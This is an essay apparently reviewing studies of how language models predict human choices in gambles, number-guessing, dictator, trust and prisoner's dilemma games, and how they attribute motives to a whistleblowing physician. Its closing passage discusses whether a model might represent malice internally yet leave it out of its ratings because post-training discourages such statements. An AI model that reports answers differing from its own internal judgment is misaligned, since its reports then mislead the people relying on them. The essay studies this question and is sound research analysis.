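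To use a trust score to predict a model's advice, researchers would have to show that models with lower scores are less likely to recommend forgiving the friend who cheated. They would need to test several dozen models and ask for the advice in a separate conversation, so that the questionnaire could not influence it.

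## Predicting how rationally people choose

*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested how rational models expect people to be by comparing the predictions of five models, released in 2024 or earlier, with people's actual choices. When the models reasoned step by step, they predicted that people would choose much more rationally than they actually had.

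The models may predict rational choices because they assume that people are rational, or because they work out the best choice themselves and report it as their prediction. The difference matters for advice, because only a model that actually assumes people are rational would be expected to apply that assumption to new questions about them.

### Choices between gambles

Liu and colleagues used choices13k, a collection of 13,006 problems in which people chose between two gambles. At least 15 people answered each problem, five times each. The researchers kept the 9,831 problems in which participants were told all the probabilities and received feedback.

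They compared the choices with a simple standard, expected value, which is the average amount a gamble would pay if someone played it many times. To calculate it, one multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose someone can take $4 for certain or a gamble that pays $10 half the time and nothing otherwise. The expected value of the gamble is

0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × $0 = $5,

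so a person who always maximises expected value takes the gamble. Many people would take the $4. Psychologists have found that people tend to avoid risk when a gain is fairly likely and to seek it when a gain is unlikely, as with lottery tickets. With losses, the pattern reverses.

Taking the $4 can be rational, because someone may need the first few dollars more than the next few. If the value of money to her grows with its square root, the certain $4 is worth √4 = 2 and the gamble only 0.5 × √10 ≈ 1.6, so the certain money serves her aims better. In this study, "more rational" means closer to maximising expected value, which is narrower than choosing well given one's aims. It also differs from rationality on Wrightsman's scale, which is about self-knowledge and strength of will.

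### Predicting and simulating

The researchers asked about the gambles in three ways. To get a prediction, they described a person facing two gambling machines and asked which one the person would choose. They also asked what percentage of a group would choose each machine. For a simulation, they told the model "You need to make a choice" and asked which machine it chose.

A model that maximises expected value in its own choices is mistaken about people only if it predicts that they will do the same and they don't. The simulation prompt contained no instruction to act like a human participant, so the model's answers are probably best treated as its own choices.

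The models answered either immediately or after reasoning step by step. The table shows how closely their predictions about one person correlated with human choices and with the expected-value rule. The researchers tested Claude 3 Opus only with reasoning.

| Model | Human choices, immediate answer | Human choices, after reasoning | Expected value, immediate answer | Expected value, after reasoning |
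|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | 0.58 | – | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

People's choices correlated with expected value at only 0.48. The error figures published with these correlations imply that most people chose the gamble with the higher expected value in about 74 per cent of the problems, while GPT-4o, after reasoning, predicted that they would do so in about 97 per cent.

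Reasoning brought the predictions a little closer to human choices and much closer to expected value. The immediate answers did not match human choices well either. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4 Turbo's immediate answers. The best fit was a mixture in which the answers usually weighted probabilities correctly but sometimes ignored them.

Predictions about one person can exaggerate how uniform a model expects people to be. A model that expects 60 per cent of people to choose machine A should answer A every time, because that is the best single guess. Asking for percentages avoids this problem. GPT-4o's correlation with expected value was then lower, at 0.85, but still far above the human figure. Its percentages were also too extreme. By a rough calculation from the published results, answering "50 per cent" to every problem would have produced a mean squared error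 of about 0.05, compared with 0.13 for GPT-4o.

The prompts may also have made the predictions more rational by stating that each person was choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". Taken literally, this goal is a good reason to predict choices with the expected-value rule, whatever the model would otherwise predict about people's attitudes to risk.

### Working backwards from a choice

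In a second experiment, the models inferred what someone likes from what she chose. Liu and colleagues adapted a study by the psychologist Alan Jern and his colleagues, who showed people 47 choices between bags of sweets. Participants ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular colour. Someone who takes a bag with one black sweet over a bag with four other colours probably likes black a lot, but if there was only one bag, her choice is no evidence of what she likes.

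The standard mathematical account assumes that people usually, but not always, take the option they value most. With two bags,

P(choose bag 1) = e^U₁ / (e^U₁ + e^U₂),

where U₁ and U₂ are the total values of the sweets in each bag and e is about 2.72. Suppose the four other sweets are worth 1 each, so their bag is worth 4. If the black sweet is worth 2 to the chooser, she will take it about 12 per cent of the time. If it is worth 6, she will take it about 88 per cent of the time. An observer who thought these two values equally likely beforehand should therefore, after seeing her take the black sweet, put the chance that it is worth 6 at 88 per cent. This step from choices back to preferences is an application of Bayes' rule.

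People's rankings correlated at 0.98 with the rankings this account predicts. GPT-4o's rankings, made after reasoning, correlated at 0.95 with the account's and 0.97 with people's. When electric shocks replaced sweets, GPT-4o's rankings matched people's less closely (0.87), but still more closely than they matched those of any of the rational accounts (0.74 at most).

This agreement makes it harder to claim that models are simply wrong about people. Nobody measured how much the choosers liked black sweets, so the experiment could only test whether models interpret choices as people do, and the stronger models largely did. If expecting others to be rational is a mistake, people seem to make it too. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people predicted that others would be closer to risk-neutral than they themselves were. But Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict the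 choices in choices13k, so their results don't show whether GPT-4o predicts those choices worse than an ordinary person would.

They suggest that developers should treat matching people's behaviour and matching people's expectations as separate goals. An assistant explaining what a friend's choice of restaurant suggests about her tastes may do well to make the same inferences people would, but an assistant estimating how many customers will buy an extended warranty needs to know how people behave.

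The two experiments also involve different ideas of rationality. Someone who takes the certain $4 is still choosing what she prefers, and an observer can infer from her choice that she dislikes risk. A model could therefore interpret the choices between sweets well without expecting anyone to maximise expected value. One consistent assumption about people could explain both sets of results, as Liu and colleagues think, but the results don't require it.

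### The guess-the-number game

In the guess-the-number game, players have to predict how far other people will reason. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* traces the idea to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who imagined a newspaper contest in which readers won by picking the faces that other readers found most attractive.

In a common version, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Suppose three players pick 60, 40 and 20. The average is 40 and two-thirds of it is 26.7, so the player who picked 20 wins. Someone who expects the others to pick at random, averaging 50, should pick about 33. Someone who expects the others to have worked that out should pick about 22, and the next step leads to 15. Repeating this reasoning forever leads to 0. This is the Nash equilibrium, meaning that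 when everyone picks 0, no player can do better by changing only their own number. Most people stop much earlier. Students in a 1995 experiment by the economist Rosemarie Nagel picked 36.7 on average.

Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, gave 16 versions of the game to Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They collected 50 answers from each model for each version. The versions copied earlier experiments with people, and the prompts described the same kinds of opponents. Some were students or people at academic conferences. Others were angry or sad, or had scored high or low on a test of whether they stop to check an intuitive answer.

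All five models adjusted to these descriptions by picking lower numbers against people with high scores on the reflection test than against people with low scores. In a version where the winning number was half the average, Claude Sonnet 4 picked 5.4 on average against the high scorers and 21.0 against the low scorers.

The models usually picked lower numbers than people had in the same version of the game. HSE University's article concludes that the models often play "too smart" and lose because they overestimate how logical people are.

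But a model can pick a low number without overestimating how rationally people choose. The winning number is a fraction of the average, so a player who knows exactly how people play should pick a number below their average. The next table compares the models' averages with this target, which is the human average multiplied by the fraction in the rules. It covers the 18-player versions for which Alekseenko and colleagues give exact human averages.

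| Opponents | Fraction | Human average | Target | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students of various subjects | 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Students of various subjects | 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students | 2/3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
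| Game theory conference audience | 2/3 | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

Of the 20 model averages, 11 are below the target and nine are above it. Only Llama 4 Maverick's averages were all too low. Against first-year economics students, the other four models picked numbers that were too high, as if they expected the students to reason less than the students actually did. The results suggest that Llama 4 Maverick overestimates human reasoning in this game, but not that models in general do.

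The answers are harder to interpret because the prompt described a game with a winner, but also described the model as having the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. The model should aim for the target if the task is to win, but pick a typical student's number if the task is to imitate one. The answers were too sophisticated as imitations of students.

The models also made mistakes in the two-player version of the game, where the lower number always wins and 0 is therefore the best choice against any opponent. None of the models' explanations included this point, and their average choices against a first-year economics student ranged from 18.7 to 26.0.

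### A view of people or the model's own answer

To test whether a model is predicting someone's choice or only giving its own solution, researchers can keep the problem fixed and change the description of the person choosing. If the model is only giving its own solution, its prediction should stay the same. Researchers can also ask the model in a separate conversation what it would choose. The most useful problems are those in which most people take the gamble with the lower expected value, because a model can't predict those choices correctly by calculating the best answer.

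Liu and colleagues' results allow part of this comparison. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, its own choices correlated with expected value at 0.93, almost the same as its predictions of people's choices. In a follow-up, they asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of men and women in three age groups, and of a monkey. Its predictions correlated with expected value at 0.96 to 0.97 for the people and 0.87 for the monkey.

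GPT-4o evidently made some allowance for the monkey, but far too little if it was predicting what a monkey would do. More plausibly, it worked out the best choice and let that influence its prediction. Its predictions for the monkey matched human choices better than its predictions for people did (0.63, compared with 0.53 to 0.55). On this evidence, Liu and colleagues have shown that these models make overly rational predictions about gambles, but not that the models assume people are rational in general.

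*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) made a cleaner comparison by giving 28 models the two-thirds game and varying whether the prompt described their opponents as humans, other AI models or AI models "like you". Twenty-one of the models picked clearly lower numbers against AIs. GPT-5 typically picked about 22 against humans and 0 against other AIs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked 20 and 9. GPT-5 can therefore find the equilibrium but picks a higher number against people. By contrast, GPT-3.5 Turbo typically picked 50 and GPT-4.1 nano typically picked 0, whoever the opponents were.

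Kim concludes that the 21 models consider humans less rational than AIs, and describes this pattern as a form of self-awareness. But a model could produce the same pattern without self-awareness if it had read that people usually stop after one or two steps of reasoning. It is also unclear whether these models misjudge people. Picking 22 is right if the human players average 33, and the human averages in the table above range from 19 to 37.

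Since the game is famous, the models may also just be recalling the published human results. Similarly, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) suggests that a model retrieves a standard depth of reasoning for a familiar type of game and keeps to it. In a repeated game about contributing to a shared pot, people gave less as the rounds went on, but the models did not. Teo tested only the older Qwen 2.5 family, so the result may not hold for newer models. If it does, a model might start with a sensible guess about a user's business rival and then fail to revise it when the rival proves unusually shrewd.

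### Evidence from 2026 models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the gamble predictions with 2026 models, but studies of how newer models make their own choices suggest what a repeat might find. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models that reason before answering follow the axioms of rational choice more often than models that don't. These axioms require choices to be consistent. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice should prefer tea to juice. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that leading reasoning models made risky choices much like those of a rational chooser who is neutral about risk, while conversational models were less predictable. If a model's own answer influences its predictions, reasoning models may overestimate people's rationality at least as much as GPT-4o did.

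*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions more directly. It gave 20 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, records of real people playing economic games online. It scored models separately on predicting a person's move and on playing to win, so a model could not do well at both by giving the same answer.

Models predicted a person's next move after seeing that person's earlier rounds. Even the most accurate model, Claude Opus 5, was off by an average of 17.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1, which is more than a year older, was almost as accurate (18.1), and GPT-5.6 Sol was less accurate (22.0). These averages cover several games, including some about sharing money, so they reflect more than how well models predict rationality. They suggest that greater general capability has not made models much better at predicting individuals.

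In the two-thirds game, the models played against the recorded choices of real people. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, winning 17 per cent of their sessions, while GPT-5.6 Sol won 10 per cent. Huang and colleagues take the low win rates as a sign that the task is still hard. But whether these rates are low depends on group size, since an average player in a group of 18 would win about 6 per cent of the time. A win rate also doesn't show whether a model lost by expecting too much or too little reasoning from people.

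The models more clearly underestimated how much people differ. Huang and colleagues compared the spread of predictions with the spread of human answers on nine tasks, including personality surveys and games. For the leading general-purpose models, the standard deviation of the predictions was 53 to 70 per cent of that of the human answers. Centaur, a model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, reached 93 per cent, though it was among the worst at predicting individuals.

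A model can therefore be roughly right about the average person and still give poor advice about a particular one. It might advise the user whose friend cheated him to lend to the friend again on terms that make cheating unprofitable. Those terms would deter most people who think ahead, but some people cheat even when they lose more than they gain.

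## Predicting how generously people share

A rational person might keep her money or give it away, depending on what she cares about, so predictions about rational choice don't show how selfish a model predicts people will be. The dictator game measures this more directly. In it, one player decides how much money to share with a second player, who has no say.

In most other games about money, even a selfish player can have a reason to be generous. In the ultimatum game, for example, the second player can reject an offer, leaving both with nothing, so a selfish player who expects people to reject low offers will make a higher one. Capraro and colleagues chose the dictator game because the recipient can't reject the offer. The giver's decision depends only on her own preferences, so a model can predict it without also predicting what she expects the other player to do. *Benevolent Dictators?*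 (2025) lists generosity, fairness and concern for the other person among the possible reasons for giving. The game can distinguish these motives from self-interested strategy, though not from one another.

### GPT-4's forecasts

In research from 2023 and early 2024, Capraro and colleagues collected the instructions for 108 dictator-game experiments from 12 countries and asked three chatbots to predict the choices of 1,000 people in each. Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat often misunderstood the task or repeated the same mistakes, so the findings concern OpenAI's GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

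In one American experiment, the giver found ten $1 bills in an envelope and kept as many as she liked. GPT-4 estimated that 200 of the 1,000 people would keep everything, 300 would leave less than half, 350 would leave half, 100 would leave more than half and 50 would leave everything. The researchers recorded choices in steps of 10 per cent and spread each range evenly over its steps, so the 300 people became 75 at each step from 10 to 40 per cent. The average share given in this forecast works out at

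0.30 × 25% + 0.35 × 50% + 0.10 × 75% + 0.05 × 100% = 37.5%.

(Their draft lists the equal split in this example as 5 per cent instead of 35, which looks like a misprint.)

Ninety-four of the experiments used the standard game. The averages in the table cover all 94, and the other rows cover the 41 experiments for which the researchers had the full range of people's choices.

| | People | GPT-4's forecast |
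|---|---|---|
| Average share given | 30.6% | 42.4% |
| Gave nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Gave half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Gave everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |

GPT-4 correctly predicted that choices would cluster at giving nothing, half or everything, but it overestimated average giving in 74 of the 94 experiments. An earlier review of 616 dictator-game experiments found that people gave 28.3 per cent on average, so the human figures here are not unusually low.

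GPT-4 predicted that too few people would keep all the money and too few would split it equally, so its error was not just a small, uniform overestimate of generosity. Its largest error was predicting that about 13 too many people in every hundred would give everything away. If 13 people in a hundred switched from giving nothing to giving everything, the average share given would rise by 13 percentage points, slightly more than the whole gap between GPT-4's predicted average and the actual one.

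Eight of the experiments also let the giver take some of the recipient's money. Earlier research had found that this option makes people less likely to give anything and less likely to split equally. GPT-4 predicted both changes. It predicted that 55.5 per cent of people would give something, compared with 77.4 per cent in the standard game. But it predicted average giving of 17.6 per cent, whereas the actual average was −16.7 per cent, meaning that people took money on average.

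This result casts some doubt on the idea that the standard game measures concern for others. Someone who gives purely because she cares about the recipient has no reason to act differently when she is also allowed to take. If the option changes what she does, she may have been giving partly to avoid making the meanest choice available, and keeping everything looks less mean when she could also take from the other person. GPT-4's predictions reflected this effect but greatly underestimated it.

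The last six experiments offered only two choices, giving everything or giving nothing, and differed in the verb used to describe the choices. Five per cent of people made the altruistic choice when the instructions used "boost", and 29 per cent did when they used "steal", although the money at stake was the same. GPT-4 predicted 36.8 and 55 per cent, respectively. It correctly predicted that "steal" would produce the most altruism but overestimated how much "boost" would produce.

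### Evidence from newer models

Capraro and colleagues published a later version of their study in 2025 as a public benchmark, so researchers can ask newer models for the same forecasts. Evidence about the models of 2026 is mostly indirect. BehaviorBench included games about sharing money, but the average size of a model's errors does not show whether it expected too much or too little generosity. In the trust-game study described earlier, GPT-4.1 and human participants had similar expectations about how much a stranger would return, which suggests that at least one later model is no more optimistic than people in that setting.

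A 2026 benchmark appears to offer broader evidence of optimism. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models for the probability that something would go well, such as a student passing an exam, and separately for the probability that it would not. They scored each pair of answers with the formula

skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)).

Fourteen models had positive average scores, which Cho and Koshiyama describe as optimistic, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative ones. However, the formula is equivalent to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so a positive score shows only that the two probabilities add up to more than 100. A model that puts success at 70 and failure at 45 scores +15, the same as a gloomier model that puts success at 45 and failure at 70. Cho and Koshiyama also look at the two probabilities separately, but they base their count of 14 optimistic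 models on the combined score. That count therefore cannot show that newer models expect good outcomes, let alone that they expect people to be generous.

### How models play and what they expect

Many more studies have tested how models play these games themselves, but a model's own generosity is a poor guide to what it expects of people. A person can likewise give half her money to a stranger while believing that most people would keep everything.

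GPT-4 expected people to be more generous than they are, yet *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) found GPT-4 itself "particularly unforgiving and selfish" in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does best by defecting while the other cooperates. GPT-4 kept defecting in retaliation after the other player defected once.

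In the dictator game, models differ widely in how much they give. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) that Llama 3.1 8B gave away 46.4 per cent of its money on average. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models all gave more than people. But of the ten models in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, four were consistently more generous than people, two consistently less generous, and four varied with the amount at stake. A review in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) concludes that models are generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to the game-theoretic equilibrium than people, which could mean either sharing the money equally or keeping it all.

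Llama's behaviour in the trust game makes it less likely that its generosity reflects faith in people. In this game, money sent to the other player can bring a return. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama sent only 16.4 per cent of its money. People send about half in the trust game and give away about 28 per cent in the dictator game. Llama therefore sent little when its return depended on the other player, even though it gave freely when it could get nothing back. This may reflect low expectations of others, or Llama may have treated the trust game as an investment that called for caution.

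*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with people across 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Players got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 4 and the other got nothing. The prompt called the choices "blue" and "yellow" to make the models less likely to recognise the game.

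People cooperated in 56.1 per cent of rounds when they kept the same partner and in only 28.5 per cent when their partners kept changing, which makes sense because it is harder to build trust with someone one may not meet again. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated every time in both conditions. Gemma 7B cooperated 93 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 88 per cent with changing ones, and Falcon 7B was similarly cooperative. Unlike people, Phi Mini MoE cooperated less with a fixed partner (28 per cent of the time) than with changing ones (50 per cent).

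These results do not show that the models expected too much of others. With a fixed partner, Qwen scored 300 points, while people averaged 212. A player who always cooperates can score 300 only if the partner always cooperates too. Qwen's partner was another copy of Qwen, so if Qwen expected it to cooperate, it was right. The prompt also told each model to maximise its own points and described it as "a human decision-maker", so its choices were partly an imitation of a person.

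The order of the options could also have mattered. In the prompt, blue always stood for cooperation and came first. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran 12 open models through a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Just swapping the order of the two actions lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3 14B and by 40 points in Llama 3.1 8B, which Gao and Raffo also tested. Some of the cooperation Gao and Raffo recorded may therefore have come from a tendency to pick the first option.

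Bin Tareaf's wider results suggest that high cooperation is common among small open models but not universal. With the original prompt, ten of his 12 models cooperated at least 73 per cent of the time and the other two at most 7 per cent. None fell within the range of 20 to 50 per cent that he took from studies of people. A model's measured cooperation can also depend on whether the prompt asks it to reason first. Telling Qwen3 8B to reason step by step reduced its cooperation by 99 percentage points.

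When a model is told to play a particular kind of person, its choices become more like predictions, because it has to work out what such a person would do. When Zhang and colleagues gave Llama a selfish persona, its average gift in the dictator game fell from 46.4 to 22.1 per cent, while a generous persona raised it only to 49.1 per cent. The "selfish" Llama was closer than the ordinary one to the human average of about 28 per cent. But about a third of the people in the experiments that Capraro and colleagues collected gave nothing, so a selfish character who gives away a fifth of her money is still rather generous. However, Llama may have kept everything in some runs and split the money equally in others, which the average would not show.

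*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) describes earlier work in which a GPT-3 model, by default, consistently chose whatever produced the largest total for both players. To reproduce human choices, the researchers in that earlier work had to add selfishness deliberately, by simulating a population in which 52 per cent of the players were selfish, 32 per cent cared about the total and 15 per cent cared about equality.

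### Steering generosity and expectations separately

A single internal representation of generosity might affect both how a model acts and how it expects others to act. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested this by building two steering directions in Qwen 2.5-7B, one for the model's own altruism and one for the altruism it expects from others.

To build the altruism direction, Sun and Zhang had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 50 moral dilemmas on topics like giving to charity and helping coworkers. Qwen answered each dilemma under five instructions that encouraged self-sacrifice and five that encouraged self-interest. GPT-4.1 mini rated every answer for altruism from 0 to 100. Sun and Zhang kept only the pairs of answers in which the altruistic one scored at least 50 and the self-interested one scored below 50.

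Qwen processes text in 28 successive stages, called layers. For each layer ℓ, Sun and Zhang averaged the activations over the whole of each answer and then calculated

x⁽ℓ⁾ = (1/n) Σ (Pᵢ⁽ℓ⁾ − Nᵢ⁽ℓ⁾),

where n is the number of pairs, Pᵢ stands for the activations from the altruistic answer in pair i, and Nᵢ for those from the self-interested answer. The direction x is therefore the average difference between the two kinds of answer. To steer Qwen, they added a multiple of this direction, β, to its activations at layer 20 while it was writing:

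new activations = a⁽²⁰⁾ + βx⁽²⁰⁾.

If activations were just two numbers, averaging (3, 1) in altruistic answers and (1, 2) in self-interested ones, the direction would be the difference, (2, −1). Steering with β = 2 would add 4 to the first number and subtract 2 from the second.

Without steering, Qwen gave away $15 of its $100 in the dictator game. Steering with β = 3 raised this to $55. Steering in the opposite direction had a weaker effect, and beyond β = −2 Qwen's offers rose again. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not be the exact opposite of altruism inside the model. Very strong steering in either direction also made Qwen's answers less coherent.

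Qwen's language sometimes changed more than its choices did. In a game where it had already cost the other player $100 and could decide how much to repay, strong steering tripled the altruism ratings of its answers but increased the repayment by only half. Steering with a forgiveness direction, built in the same way, made the model talk more about second chances after a betrayal in the trust game, but it sent less money, often about $30, as a cautious step towards rebuilding confidence. Its advice about the friend who cheated could also sound more forgiving while recommending less trust.

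For the expected-altruism direction, the paired instructions told Qwen to assume either that people are "naturally inclined to be generous" or that they pursue their own interests. Sun and Zhang then reversed the games, so that Qwen predicted how much the other player would give it. Steering along the expected-altruism direction changed these predictions more than steering along the altruism direction did, and it moved them the intended way more consistently. If both directions had captured the same general idea of generosity, they should have changed the predictions about equally. Sun and Zhang conclude that the model has partly separate representations of its own altruism and other players' altruism.

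Another possible reason for the difference is that the expected-altruism direction came from answers about how other people behave, so it may suit any question that asks for a prediction. A stronger test would also check whether this direction leaves Qwen's own giving mostly unchanged, but Sun and Zhang do not report that comparison. The games also called the other player "Agent 2", which need not mean a person. The evidence comes from one small model. GPT-4.1 mini both selected the answers used to build the directions and judged the results, so any quirk in how it identifies altruism could have affected both stages.

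Zhang and colleagues provide independent evidence that steering can change generosity, though not that it can change expectations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into simpler components, to find 2,048 components associated with the difference between generous and selfish personas in Llama. They built a steering direction from about a third of these. Steering towards generosity raised the share Llama sent in the trust game from 16.4 to 43.2 per cent, and steering towards selfishness reduced it to 2.8 per cent. The same steering had negligible effects on three reasoning puzzles with numerical answers, so it did not just make Llama write larger numbers. But players may send more because they are more generous or because they expect more back, and Zhang and colleagues did not ask Llama to predict how much it would get back.

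### Why GPT-4 overestimated generosity

Part of GPT-4's error may reflect uncertainty. A forecaster who knew nothing about people might spread them evenly over the 11 possible amounts, from 0 to 100 per cent, and would then predict average giving of 50 per cent. By a rough calculation, combining the real pattern, weighted at about 40 per cent, with this even spread, weighted at 60 per cent, gives the same average as GPT-4's forecast, 42.4 per cent. In the combined forecast, 16 per cent of people split equally and 19 per cent give nothing, fairly close to GPT-4's figures of 15.7 and 22.3. But only 9 per cent give everything, compared with GPT-4's 21.6, so uncertainty can't explain GPT-4's most distinctive mistake.

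Capraro and colleagues suggest two other causes. The training text may portray people favourably, and post-training on human ratings may have taught GPT-4 to describe people in an agreeable way. Researchers could separate these by comparing a base model's forecasts with those of the assistant made from it, using the same questions. If the training text is responsible, the base model should be too optimistic as well. GPT-4's base version is not public, but many open models are available in both forms.

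Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, made a similar comparison with other games. They tested 120 pairs of open models on 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games, such as bargaining over a price. The base model predicted people's decisions better in 213 of the 235 comparisons that met their quality criteria. They argue that post-training pushes a model's predictions towards behaviour that people approve of, whereas real players also bluff and take revenge.

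This theory could explain why GPT-4 predicted too much generosity and why other models predicted overly rational choices between gambles, since in both cases the predictions were closer to what a person ought to do. The same pressure might also make models read people's motives too charitably. But the results of Shapira and colleagues support the theory less for simple one-round games, like the dictator game, because the post-trained model predicted people better in 57 of 71 comparisons on such games.

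Their measure of accuracy was a correlation, so it also cannot detect a general overestimate. A model that predicted 12 points too much generosity in every experiment would score as well as one that was right every time. In the only comparison Lopez-Sola and colleagues made between a base model and its assistant version, post-training made Llama's view of the world bleaker. Post-training is still a plausible cause of GPT-4's optimism, but there is little direct evidence for it.

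Published experiments are a less likely cause of the overestimate. If GPT-4 had been reproducing their results, its forecasts should have been close to the human figures, at least for older studies. But Capraro and colleagues found the same overestimate when they looked only at papers available before 2021, when GPT-4's training data ended, and found no significant link between a forecast's error and the paper's citation count.

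Other models do seem to rely on familiar experimental results. Bin Tareaf changed the ultimatum game so that rejecting an offer earned the player 40 points, so a player should refuse anything lower. Qwen3 32B rejected offers of up to 30 points but accepted 33 and 37, which were 7 and 3 points less than it would have earned by rejecting them. Its cut-off was close to that of people in the ordinary game, who tend to reject offers below about a third of the money.

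A model that had learned the dictator-game results perfectly could still mispredict how generous people are in ordinary life. Participants in the game receive money they did nothing to earn, and the instructions ask them how much of it to give away. Most people who could give money to a stranger earned that money themselves, and nobody has asked them to share it. Such details matter a lot. In the experiments that added a "take" option, that one extra choice changed the average from giving to taking. To find out whether models are too optimistic about everyday generosity, researchers would need to test their forecasts of decisions outside the laboratory, such as how many customers speak up when a cashier gives them too much change.

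## Explaining why a whistleblower acted

A model's forecast of what people will do doesn't show why it expects them to do it. GPT-4 might have predicted large gifts because it assumed that people care about strangers, or that they hate to look mean. Wu and Shi asked models about motives directly, using the story of Dr Bauer, the physician whose colleague bills an insurer for services he never provided. They also examined one model's internal representations to find out whether its low ratings for malice reflect them or leave something out.

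### The motives people and models gave Dr Bauer

The story has four endings. Dr Bauer keeps quiet, or he tells the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper. Readers rate 12 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Three are about duty ("wanted to do the right thing"), three about concern for others ("wanted to help others"), three about self-interest ("wanted to benefit themselves") and three about intent to harm ("wanted to humiliate others").

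Two German samples, of 125 and 742 people, had rated the story in earlier research. The table shows the average of the two samples, using figures from *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026), a study of five other models.

| What Dr Bauer does | Duty | Concern for others | Self-interest | Intent to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
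| Keeps quiet | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Tells the compliance department | 5.4 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Tells the authorities | 4.9 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Tells a newspaper | 3.8 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 3.7 |

People mostly disagreed that Dr Bauer wanted to harm anyone. Their average passed the midpoint of 3.5 only with the newspaper ending, and only slightly.

Wu and Shi gave the story to Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, and to four Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supported Wu's research but had no role in the study. For each ending, each model answered as 200 invented Germans whose ages, genders and student status matched the human samples. The next table shows how far the models' ratings differed from people's when Dr Bauer reported his colleague.

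| Motive | Gemma 4 12B | The four Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | −0.08 (compliance), +0.60 (authorities), +1.36 (newspaper) | Within 0.4 (compliance, authorities), +0.47 to +1.21 (newspaper) |
| Concern for others | +0.87 to +1.16 | +0.59 to +1.59 |
| Self-interest | −1.24 to −0.87 | −1.46 to −0.10 |
| Intent to harm | −0.97 to −0.47 | −1.71 to −0.08 |

All five models were more charitable than people, though some of the Claude differences were tiny. Like people, Gemma gave its highest ratings for intent to harm when Dr Bauer went to the newspaper, but even those ratings were on the disagreeing side of the midpoint.

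When Dr Bauer kept quiet, Gemma rated him lower than people did on all four motives, including duty (by 0.37) and concern for others (by 0.85). Ratings of the silent Dr Bauer varied widely among the five models that Wu and Dreher tested. On self-interest, Llama 3.1 8B gave him 2.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave him 4.8, compared with 3.8 from the matching human sample. But all five rated him as more concerned for others if he reported than if he kept quiet, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points. In that human sample, reporting made almost no difference to this rating (−0.01). The models' ratings may reflect an assumption that people who do the right thing do it for kind reasons, which is narrower than an assumption that people are good.

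Comparing only moral verdicts would have missed this, because most of the five models broadly reproduced the human ranking of Dr Bauer's moral character across the four endings. In people, though, each extra point for intent to harm went with a character rating about 0.14 lower, while in four of the five models this link was weaker or missing. That difference is hard to measure in models that rarely rate intent to harm highly.

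### Telling an absent belief from a suppressed one

A low rating for malice may mean that the model doesn't attribute any malice to Dr Bauer. It may also mean that the model represents malice internally but leaves it out of the rating, because post-training has discouraged such statements about people who expose fraud. This would be social desirability bias. High ratings for duty are ambiguous in the same way, since the model may represent a strong sense of duty or may represent a weak one and overstate it in the rating.

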